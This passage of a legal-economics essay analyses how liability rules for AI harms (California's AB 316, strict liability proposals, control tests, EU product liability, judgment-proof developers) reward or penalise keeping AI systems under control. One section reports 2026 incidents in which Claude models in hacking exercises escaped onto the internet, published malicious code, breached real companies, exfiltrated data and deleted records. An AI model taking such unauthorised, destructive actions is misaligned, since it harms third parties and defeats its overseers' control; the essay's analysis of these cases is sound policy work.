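The rule's one weakness in the model is that careful operators use their robots too much, because they do not expect to pay for accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could record how much each customer uses a robot and charge a fee to match the risk. Manufacturers would also want records that could prove an operator's carelessness. They would have reasons to keep updating robots after sale, and to lease them or set expiry dates so that they could withdraw old models. These measures would all help a manufacturer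 keep control of its product.

These results apply to robots with a human operator, even one who only does maintenance and responds to warnings. Guerra and colleagues leave out fully autonomous robots, for which the operator's incentives no longer matter. Without an operator to blame, the manufacturer would pay for every accident that was not the victim's fault, so the rule would not reward it for making a robot more autonomous.

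A developer might use the exception for careless operators to avoid liability by requiring users to approve each of an agent's actions and then blaming the user who approved the harmful one. In the model, operators take due care because carelessness would cost them money. But a person who has to approve thousands of actions probably cannot examine them all. Courts would need to expect only as much supervision as a person can realistically give.

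### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has ruled out autonomy as a defense without adopting strict liability. Its AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

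The law was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy defence, but it described an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

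The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, reports that Senate amendments ended the opposition and that the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The letter compares the law to the rule that the negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot blame the dog.

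AB 316 prevents California's courts from shielding developers on the ground that their AI system acted autonomously. But victims still have to prove everything they had to prove before, so the law does little for those who cannot show carelessness or a defect.

### Proposals for stricter liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own or unexpectedly. Illinois's failed bill SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for many of the same catastrophes.

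If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the bill would let a victim claim full damages from any one of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version. This would give developers a reason to keep weights private, since they cannot recall published copies. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability.

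The bill's high thresholds are a weakness because strict liability would begin at the level of harm a developer is least likely to be able to pay for. Weil would use smaller accidents to charge developers for catastrophic risk, but the bill would leave those accidents under existing law. It does count harm over any 12-month period, so many smaller losses could add up to a catastrophe.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that victims could bring product liability claims (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). This would settle whether software counts as a product, but American courts often judge design defects by a standard close to negligence.

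The hacking incidents of 2026 led to further proposals. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley promoted a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill, written with Senator Chris Murphy, includes civil and criminal liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes its standard differently, as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. The difference matters because a "reasonable limits" test resembles negligence, and recklessness is harder to prove.

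Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability. He warned that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Of these federal proposals, the CLAIM Act comes closest to Weil's.

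The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for developers and, Stan reports, override state AI laws. A broad enough override could displace AB 316.

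### A test case: Claude's escapes in 2026

Four incidents at Anthropic show how the competing rules would apply. The company disclosed three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it published a fuller account that added a fourth, a January incident that it had not found until August.

In each incident, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise, built by an outside partner, in which it had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on released models.

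In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of harmful code on PyPI, an online library that supplies most of the software Python programmers install. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

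Suppose the victims of Mythos 5 lost $5 million. That figure is invented, and the table shows who might owe it.

| Position | Who would owe the $5 million | What Anthropic would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system itself liable | Mythos 5, from any fund or insurance provided for it | Its contribution to the fund or insurance, and possibly damages if victims proved negligence |
| Reject personhood and rely on ordinary liability | Anthropic, its partner or both, if victims proved negligence or a defect | Up to $5 million |
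| Use a compensation fund | The fund | Nothing extra under a flat levy, or $5 million if it had to repay the fund |
| Keep developers strictly liable | Anthropic | $5 million, plus any punitive damages |

If victims of the attack had sued Mythos 5 itself, they could have collected only from assets or insurance that someone else had provided. During the attack, the model needed a phone number to register an email address but could not find the money to pay for one. If no assets or insurance had been available and the law had also barred claims against Anthropic, the victims would have received nothing. The A-corp proposal would still let victims sue a negligent developer.

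The victims would have a fairly strong case under ordinary negligence law, because checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet takes little effort, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A product liability claim is less certain, because a court might not treat a model under test as a product that Anthropic had put on the market. AB 316 would stop Anthropic from arguing in a Californian court that Claude had acted on its own, but Anthropic could still blame its partner.

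A fund could pay the victims without waiting for a court to divide the blame. Most caps would not affect a $5 million loss, and neither would SB 3444, because it covered only much larger disasters. But a shield that had no such threshold and protected developers whenever nobody intervened might have excused Anthropic, because no human took part in the exchanges during the seven test runs in these incidents. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

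Under strict liability, Anthropic would pay the $5 million even if the mistake was entirely its partner's, and could then try to recover the money from the partner. The punitive damages Weil proposes would depend on how dangerous the tests were. If a jury found a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's bill would add nothing, because the harm was too small.

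Manufacturer residual liability is harder to apply because it depends on who counts as the operator. If a court decided that the partner was the operator and had been careless, the partner would pay instead of Anthropic. The same question arises for another Mythos 5 incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had been deliberately given internet access and then took unauthorised actions.

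### When a developer cannot pay

Anthropic could easily pay $5 million in damages, but no company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and a small developer might be unable to cover much smaller losses. Shavell and other economists have long recognised that liability, however strict, deters companies too little when they can't pay for the harm they might cause. Guerra and colleagues add that a manufacturer that has gone out of business will not respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

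Weil's near-miss damages are one answer, as long as warnings are common. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find affordable insurance, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, could not release the model. An article in Lawfare proposes that frontier AI companies share residual liability, so that the others would pay what one company could not. This would give them a reason to watch each other's safety, though competitors might be unwilling to open their systems to inspection.

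These answers make the proposal depend on more than lawsuits. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also accepts that liability only weakly influences governments, which respond more to political pressure than to costs, so it would do little to restrain developers if the state took them over.

### The cost to useful products

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability could hinder innovation and think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages a product only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. This is true only if the developer can charge for those benefits, and Weil recommends subsidies for the ones it cannot charge for.

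The earlier example shows why a subsidy works better than a liability shield. Suppose the product earns its developer $15 million and gives other people $30 million of benefits the developer cannot charge for. With version C, the total benefit is $45 million and the total cost is $30 million, so society would be better off with the product. But under strict liability the developer would lose $15 million, so it would not release the product.

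A complete shield would lead the developer to release version U, which has $60 million of expected harm and would leave society $15 million worse off than without the product. Strict liability combined with a $20 million subsidy would lead the developer to release version C and make $5 million. Society would then be $15 million better off, ignoring the cost of raising the money. Deciding which products deserve a subsidy, and how large it should be, would be hard.

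Strict liability may also interfere less with innovation than detailed rules do. Weil argues that regulators can require established safety practices but are poorly placed to make companies discover new ones. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for any method that would prevent them.

Competition with other countries is a harder problem. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Weil accepts that developers might move to places with weaker liability. A foreign developer would still be liable for harming people in the United States, but victims might be unable to collect if it had few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that one with China may not be feasible.

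### Foreseeability

A developer that cannot blame its system's autonomy may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. *Operational Agency* warns that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by making it harder to tell what they intended or could have foreseen. California's AB 316 bans the autonomy defense but expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, so developers could still cite autonomy as the reason the system's behavior was unforeseeable.

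The argument's strength depends on what the developer had to foresee. American courts usually require that the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Few people would have predicted that Mythos 5 would publish a malicious Python package, but it is much easier to foresee that a model doing a hacking exercise might hack a real system. After the disclosures of 2026, other developers will struggle to claim that such accidents surprised them.

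Anthropic's publications contain evidence for both sides. The company had already reported milder forms of the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, which would help victims' claims. But its tests before release had given no sign of anything this serious, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs that the situation was simulated with signs that it was real.

Under negligence, a company that publishes the faults it finds may help future victims sue it, because they must prove that the company should have known about the fault. Strict liability would weaken this reason for silence by removing that requirement. A company would still have a financial reason not to look for accidents that nobody else had noticed, so strict liability would work better alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents.

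*Operational Agency* proposes a way to examine foreseeability without making the system a legal person. A court would look at the goals the system pursued, its ability to predict the results of its actions and the safeguards around it, then trace these back to developers' and users' choices. A developer that built a system to pursue goals over many hours, with nobody able to interrupt it, would find it harder to argue that an accident was unforeseeable.

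Foreseeability would still matter under strict liability. The rule for abnormally dangerous activities requires a foreseeable risk, and courts would still reject claims where the connection between the developer and the harm was too remote. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI feels pressure to move faster and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta may have contributed to the accident, but Weil does not think a court could plausibly hold it liable, and suggests that some direct regulation of published models may be necessary.

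## Does tying liability to control reward giving control up?

If a developer owes damages only for what it controlled, it can owe less by controlling less. In the earlier example, under an autonomy-conditional shield, the controllable version C costs its developer $30 million and version U costs nothing, so giving up control saves $30 million. With no liability for either version, giving up control would save only $10 million. This shield is therefore worse for keeping systems controllable than no liability.

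The developer of C expects to pay the extra $20 million for accidents that happen despite its controls, so better controls make the problem smaller. If C's features cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%, its expected damages would fall to $2 million, and giving up control would save $12 million. The shield does the most harm while control is useful but imperfect, which fairly describes control over AI agents now.

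### When the reward disappears

A developer might keep control anyway, because its customers want it to or because it can be held liable simply for releasing an uncontrollable system. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Net cost of C | Net cost of U | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $0 | U, by $30 million |
| Customers pay $20 million more for C | $10 million | $0 | U, by $10 million |
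| Customers pay $40 million more for C | A gain of $10 million | $0 | C, by $10 million |
| Courts hold U's developer liable for the release in one case in four | $30 million | $15 million | U, by $15 million |
| Courts hold U's developer liable for the release in three cases in four | $30 million | $45 million | C, by $15 million |
| Courts also excuse C's developer for half of C's accidents | $20 million | $0 | U, by $20 million |

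Customers would have to pay over $30 million more for C to offset the benefit of the shield. With no liability, $10 million more would be enough. A market that would have kept systems controllable with no liability law could therefore fail to do so under the shield.

Liability for the release outweighs the shield if victims of U win more than half their cases. If the developer of C were liable only for negligence, that threshold would fall to one case in six, as calculated earlier. Developers have the strongest reason to give up control when the law holds them strictly liable for controlled systems and shields them from liability for uncontrolled ones.

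In the last row, courts sometimes treat C as autonomous even though its developer could have stopped it, so the developer gains less by dropping the controls.

### Employees and contractors

Courts have long used control to decide who pays for a worker's mistakes. A company is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but usually not for those of independent contractors. According to LawShelf, which offers online law courses, a worker's status depends mainly on whether the company has the right to control how the worker does the job. Reyes (2023) explains that injury claims against ride-hailing companies depend largely on whether a court classes the driver as an employee. According to Cunningham-Parmeter's *When Amazon Drivers Kill*, Amazon and Uber both deny responsibility for crashes by arguing that their drivers are contractors.

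Arlen and MacLeod (2003) argue in *Malpractice Liability for Physicians and Managed Care Organizations* that this test penalises control. They studied American health insurers that review doctors' decisions and can refuse to pay for a treatment. Most of these insurers hire doctors as contractors. An insurer that directs its doctors closely enough to count as their employer must pay in full for their mistakes, while one that directs them less closely owes nothing, even if the doctors cannot pay.

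Suppose a mistake does $5 million of harm and the doctor has only $1 million. The distant insurer still bears about $1 million of the cost, because doctors who expect lawsuits ask for higher fees. The controlling insurer bears all $5 million, so control costs it about $4 million more. If the doctor could pay the full $5 million, fees would rise to cover it, and both insurers would bear the same cost. Control is therefore penalized because the doctor can't pay for all the harm.

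An AI agent is an extreme case of the same problem. It has no money unless someone provides a fund such as the digital peculium, and it does not ask for higher pay when its work becomes riskier. If the law treated an agent as an independent contractor, a developer that refrained from controlling it would bear none of the $5 million. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, add that vicarious liability encourages companies to hire contractors who are too poor to pay. A developer could do the equivalent by giving its agent as little money as the law allowed.

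Liability can also discourage a company from intervening. Arlen and MacLeod model this in *Torts, Expertise, and Authority* with a variable *a*, the probability that an insurer overrules a doctor. If overruling injures the patient with probability *π* and damages are *L*, an insurer that is liable only for its own decisions expects to pay *aπL*, so higher damages lead it to overrule doctors less often. An insurer that also pays for the doctors' mistakes has to compare the risk of overruling a doctor with the risk of letting the doctor's decision stand.

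Suppose the insurer's choices injure 4% of patients, the doctors' choices injure 6%, and each injury costs $100,000. If the insurer pays only for its own choices, each intervention adds $4,000 to its expected damages. If it pays for both, each intervention saves it $2,000. The Illinois immunity bill could have put AI developers in the first situation, because a developer might have lost its immunity by intervening.

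The comparison with AI is limited because an off-switch has a different purpose from an insurer's refusal to pay for surgery. In Arlen and MacLeod's model, insurers overrule doctors to save money, which lowers the quality of care, so patients may benefit when insurers do it less. The model shows that liability can change how much control a company exercises, but not that more control is always safer.

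Making the insurer liable for everything also gives it a reason to act on what it knows. Few injured patients sue, and Arlen and MacLeod note that doctors may be unable to pay damages high enough to make up for the missing lawsuits. An insurer can see signs of trouble in its own records, such as unusually long hospital stays, so it can impose a smaller penalty each time they appear. A developer with good logs could likewise correct an agent after each near miss, without waiting for a lawsuit.

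The contractor rule protects companies less than it may appear to. LawShelf notes that a company may still be liable for a contractor's work if the work is ultra-hazardous or involves a duty the company cannot delegate. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that the common belief that companies can escape liability by outsourcing or creating subsidiaries is incomplete.

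Companies also have business reasons to keep control. Amazon plans its contractors' delivery routes and has cameras in many of their vans, even though this helps injured people argue that Amazon is the real employer. Control over deliveries is evidently worth more to Amazon than the legal protection it might gain by giving that control up. The same may be true of a developer that sells agents to businesses, as long as its customers care about the same risks as third parties do.

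*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes an earlier warning that, if these rules were applied to AI, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Kolt finds a similar problem in the standard of care. Agency law expects more from an agent with special skills, so an AI agent built for one field, such as medicine, might have to meet a higher standard than a general one. The richest developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources, whose agents would be less safe.

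### Moderating online forums

In the 1990s, two American court decisions gave online services a clear reason to give up control. CompuServe, an early online service, had hired a company to manage one of its forums, and that company had hired another to produce a newsletter for the forum called Rumorville. Cubby, which had a rival product, sued CompuServe for defamation. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand, which is liable only if it knows or should know that a publication is defamatory. CompuServe won because it had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared. The court also did not hold CompuServe liable for its contractors' acts, because it had too little control over them.

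Prodigy, a competing service, presented itself as suitable for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user on a Prodigy forum accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared on its forums, so it could be liable for the message even though nobody at the company had read it.

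The judge considered the objection that this would lead services to give up control of their forums. He replied that the objection depended on the mistaken assumption that the market would not compensate a service for the extra control and liability. This is the same argument as the one about customers paying more for C, and it has the same weakness, which is that the market would have to cover the damages as well as the cost of moderation.

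Congress changed the rule less than nine months later, so nobody knows how many services would have stopped moderating. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in February 1996, protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post, and separately protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. In their report, the legislators named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision they intended to overrule.

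Section 230 removed the penalty for moderation by protecting services whether or not they moderated. In the worked example, this is like cutting the reward for giving up control from $30 million to $10 million. Most large services moderate anyway, because users and advertisers dislike abusive forums.

People who don't use a service have less influence over it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran received many angry calls and death threats. A federal appeals court held that section 230 protected AOL from liability even though Zeran had complained to AOL about the posts. An equivalent law for AI would stop punishing developers for keeping control, but it would give them little reason to pay for controls that protect only people who don't use their systems.

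### Programs that nobody can change

Some software is uncontrollable by design. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger that can run programs called smart contracts, which developers can make permanent. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main programs, in a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 because criminals, including North Korean hackers, were using it to launder money.

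In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had no power to sanction the unchangeable programs. The sanctions law applied to property, and the court reasoned that nobody can own a program if no one can alter it or stop others from using it. By giving up control of the programs, the developers had put them outside the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

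The case is weaker evidence about motives, because the developers locked the programs two years before the sanctions. It also concerned sanctions rather than damages, and it did not protect the people who had built the programs. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and held him responsible for how he and his partners had designed the service. He appealed the conviction. The Dutch decision resembles the rows of the table where the release itself creates liability.

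Several American bills on digital assets also use control as a test. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced in January 2026, would exempt developers from money transmission rules if they cannot move users' funds on their own. Giving up this control can make users safer because the developer cannot steal their money, but the developer may also be unable to freeze stolen funds.

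The CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would relax some rules for a digital asset once no person or group controls the blockchain behind it. A developer that kept an emergency off-switch might fail that test. FIT21, which the House passed in 2024, partly dealt with this problem. It would have let developers fix errors and security flaws without losing the benefits of decentralised status. An AI law with a control test could likewise exempt emergency shutdowns and security repairs.

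### The control test in European product law

The EU's new product liability directive applies a control test to AI directly. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a lack of updates needed for safety, and was within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control over updates if it supplies or approves them, or is merely able to supply them. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, warns small software companies that they can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software.

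This gives a developer with control a good reason to use it, but it may also give a developer a reason not to have control. Suppose a model has a flaw that nobody could have discovered at release. Researchers find it a year later, and it is expected to cause $20 million of harm unless the developer spends $5 million on an update. A developer that can still update its model will make the repair, because otherwise it may owe $20 million. A developer that has given up the ability to update may owe nothing, since the directive lets a manufacturer argue that scientific knowledge at release could not have revealed the defect. Keeping control costs the first developer $5 million, although the repair leaves society $15 million better off.

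Countries can remove this "development risk" defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it in most cases. In Finland, the developer that had given up control would owe the $20 million, so it would have been better off keeping control and paying for the update.

Safety regulation also reduces the reward for giving up control. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to be able to fix security flaws through updates. Under the liability directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A developer that made a product impossible to update could therefore be liable for a defect present from the first day of sale.

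Open-weight models are harder to classify because the developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old copies. A court might decide that the developer still has the ability to supply updates. But the directive's recitals excuse a manufacturer if the owner fails to install an update, and anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control becomes the manufacturer of the new version. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it. A developer could thus owe less for a published model, which it cannot shut down, than for the same model on its own servers.

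Much of the harm that AI agents do falls outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive also applies only to products on the market or in service, which may exclude models that escape during a test. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) reports that incidents before commercial release have added to calls for new European liability rules.

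Many countries will miss the directive's deadline of 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting it. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five had made no known progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament. Individuals generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so some victims will have to rely on older rules, which give developers less reason to repair a product after selling it. Even where the new rules are in force, they cover only products that go on the market after 8 December.

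### Parent companies in Ohio and Missouri

Ohio's proposed ban on AI personhood would also decide when victims can sue the parent company of an AI developer. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a victim who wanted to pierce the corporate veil would have to show one of three things:

- The company intentionally gave an AI subsidiary too little money, in order to avoid paying damages.
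- It used its corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
- It directly controlled the development, use or risk decisions of the AI system while trying to shield itself through layers of companies.

The last ground gives a parent company a reason to stay out of safety decisions. Suppose two parent companies own similar AI subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies. One reviews every model before release and can stop it, while the other only collects the profits. A victim has evidence that the first company exercised direct control, but has no such evidence against the second. The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision raises a similar problem for parent companies of polluting factories.

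The effect should be smaller than under a pure control test. Under this ground, the victim must prove both that the parent had direct control and that it was trying to shield itself. A parent can protect itself by simplifying its corporate structure and continuing to review its subsidiary's models. The other two grounds don't require proof of direct control, so a parent that kept its distance could still be liable if it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary.

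Another part of the Ohio bill encourages control. Owners must maintain proper oversight of any AI system that could affect human welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. The bill's definition of an owner includes anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer might keep this duty after giving up control. Strohacker notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that the system's creators did not program, but never uses the term again. The bill therefore contains no exception for harm that results from such behaviour.

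The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* has nearly the same grounds for holding a parent company liable and the same duty of oversight. It would also void any attempt to shift blame solely onto the AI system. Both states could remove the remaining problem by deleting direct control from the veil-piercing clause. A parent company would then be liable for underfunding its subsidiary or using it to deflect blame, no matter how closely it supervised the subsidiary's work.

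### The worry about too much control

Some writers expect liability to produce too much control. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents would own assets and trade with each other on blockchains. Xu predicts that creators or operators who were fully liable for their agents would control them tightly and limit what they could achieve. Xu would start with this kind of liability but gradually replace it with insurance and with money that each agent puts up as collateral. Xu still wants some control, in the form of emergency kill-switches for critical infrastructure.

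The health economist Patricia Danzon similarly argued that making health insurers liable for doctors' negligence could lead them to impose controls that left patients worse off. Arlen and MacLeod reply that an insurer that pays for every mistake has no reason to take a decision away from a doctor who would make it better. Their reply depends on damages equalling the harm, because excessive damages distort behaviour in their model.

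Developers could still keep too much control if they do not receive the full benefit of an agent's freedom. Suppose the developer of C could require a person to approve everything the agent does. This would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.8%, saving $4 million in expected damages, but it would slow the agent so much that society lost $15 million of benefits. If customers had been paying the full $15 million for those benefits, the developer would lose more in revenue than it saved in damages and would not require approval. If customers had been paying only $3 million, the developer would require approval and gain $1 million, while society would be $11 million worse off.

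An autonomy-conditional shield is a poor remedy for this problem because it would lead the developer to remove both the approval step and the control features that are worth their cost. A subsidy for benefits the developer cannot charge for would give it a reason to remove only the approval step.

### Liability for whoever could have kept control

Courts can avoid rewarding a loss of control by basing liability on who could have kept control. Arlen and MacLeod recommend this approach for health insurers. They would hold an insurer liable for the negligence of any doctor it could have contracted with, whether or not it supervised the doctor. An insurer that can set the terms of a contract can reward careful work and refuse to hire careless doctors. Since it couldn't escape liability by leaving doctors unsupervised, it would supervise them whenever that was worth the cost. The legal scholars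 Richard Epstein and Alan Sykes instead prefer to hold insurers liable only when they exercise control.

Kolt suggests that liability for AI agents should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. A court would look at which companies had access to safety tests and which could change the agent's design or operation.

The outcome of this test depends on which point in time courts consider. U's developer could truthfully tell a court that it was unable to stop the system on the day of the accident, but not that it was unable to add an off-switch in the months before release. If courts hold it liable based on its ability to prevent harm before release, U costs $60 million and C costs $30 million, as under full strict liability. Under the right-to-control test for employees, by contrast, a company can sign away its right to control a worker and then rely on no longer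 having it.

Some existing and proposed rules already limit the reward for giving up control. California's AB 316 prevents developers from using a system's autonomy as a defence, and Banteka's inverted scale would leave developers liable for their most autonomous systems. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, under which an employer or other principal is liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A comparable rule for AI would make a lack of supervision a reason for liability, but it would share the weaknesses of other negligence rules.

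Under American evidence law, a victim generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear of helping the victim's case. Legislators could extend the same protection to a developer that shuts down an agent or restricts its access after an accident, while still letting victims use the agent's logs as evidence of what happened.

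The approach needs limits, because many companies could have prevented a given accident. A chip maker could have refused to sell to the developer, and a cloud provider could have closed its account. Courts could restrict liability to companies for which keeping control would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. A developer that published a model's weights would often meet this test, since it could have kept the model on its own servers. A subsidy could again reward any wider benefits of publication.

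Kolt's second criterion, the resources to pay, could create a new loophole. It makes sense to look for a defendant that can compensate the victim, but if the rule excused companies without money, a developer could avoid liability by putting its riskiest system in a subsidiary with few assets and keeping its profits elsewhere.

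## What limited liability has done to corporate safety

Existing law allows a developer to put a dangerous AI system in a subsidiary with few assets. A company is an artificial person with its own debts, and its owners normally lose only what they have invested. Wagner expects an electronic person to protect its makers in the same way. Economists have measured how limited liability affects safety in factories and oil fields, and their results are the closest available evidence of how developers would respond to electronic personhood.

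### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why people who cannot pay in full for an accident do too little to prevent it. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

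Suppose the person with $30,000 could take a $2,000 precaution that would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth its cost. The table shows who would take it.

| Assets | Expected cost without the precaution | With it, under strict liability | With it, under negligence | Is the precaution worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 | No |
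| $30,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 | Only under negligence |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $2,000 | Yes |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

Negligence does better at $30,000 because taking due care removes the liability completely, while under strict liability it only halves the chance of having to pay. The same is true of the AI developer in the earlier example, whose control features cost $10 million and cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. If the developer had $400 million in assets, strict liability would lead it to drop those features, because version C, which has them, would cost it $14 million and version U, which doesn't, would cost $12 million. Under negligence it would keep them, because C would cost only $10 million. This is a reason against relying on strict liability for smaller developers, but it depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If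 victims lost more than one case in six, U would again be cheaper.

Economists also disagree about whether strict liability or negligence works better. Shavell models care as effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money, as control features do. Under both rules, a company with too few assets takes too little care.

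Judgment-proof companies also engage in too much dangerous activity. Suppose the activity in the table earns $5,000. Even with the precaution, it costs society $7,000, so nobody should do it. Under strict liability, a company with $100,000 in assets would not do it, but a company with $30,000 would, because it expects to pay only $3,000. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake by releasing a system that is too dangerous to release even in its safer version.

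Shavell considers several remedies, and all have drawbacks. Safety regulation works only if the regulator knows what to require, and a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway. A legislature could demand a minimum level of assets, but this may keep out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude a firm willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell returns to this objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) and compares such minimums with compulsory insurance. In the AI example, the minimum would have to be above $500 million to make C the cheaper version, and few start-ups could meet that.

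Another remedy is to make someone else liable too. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. For a company, the obvious candidates are its shareholders.

### Should shareholders pay?

Easterbrook and Fischel gave the best-known defence of limited liability in 1985. Investors who can lose only what they paid for their shares can own small stakes in hundreds of companies without watching how each one is run. They also do not need to check whether other shareholders could pay their part of a judgment. A share is worth the same to a millionaire and a student, so shares are easy to trade, and an outsider can buy a badly run company and replace its managers. Without limited liability, companies would find it harder to raise money from strangers.

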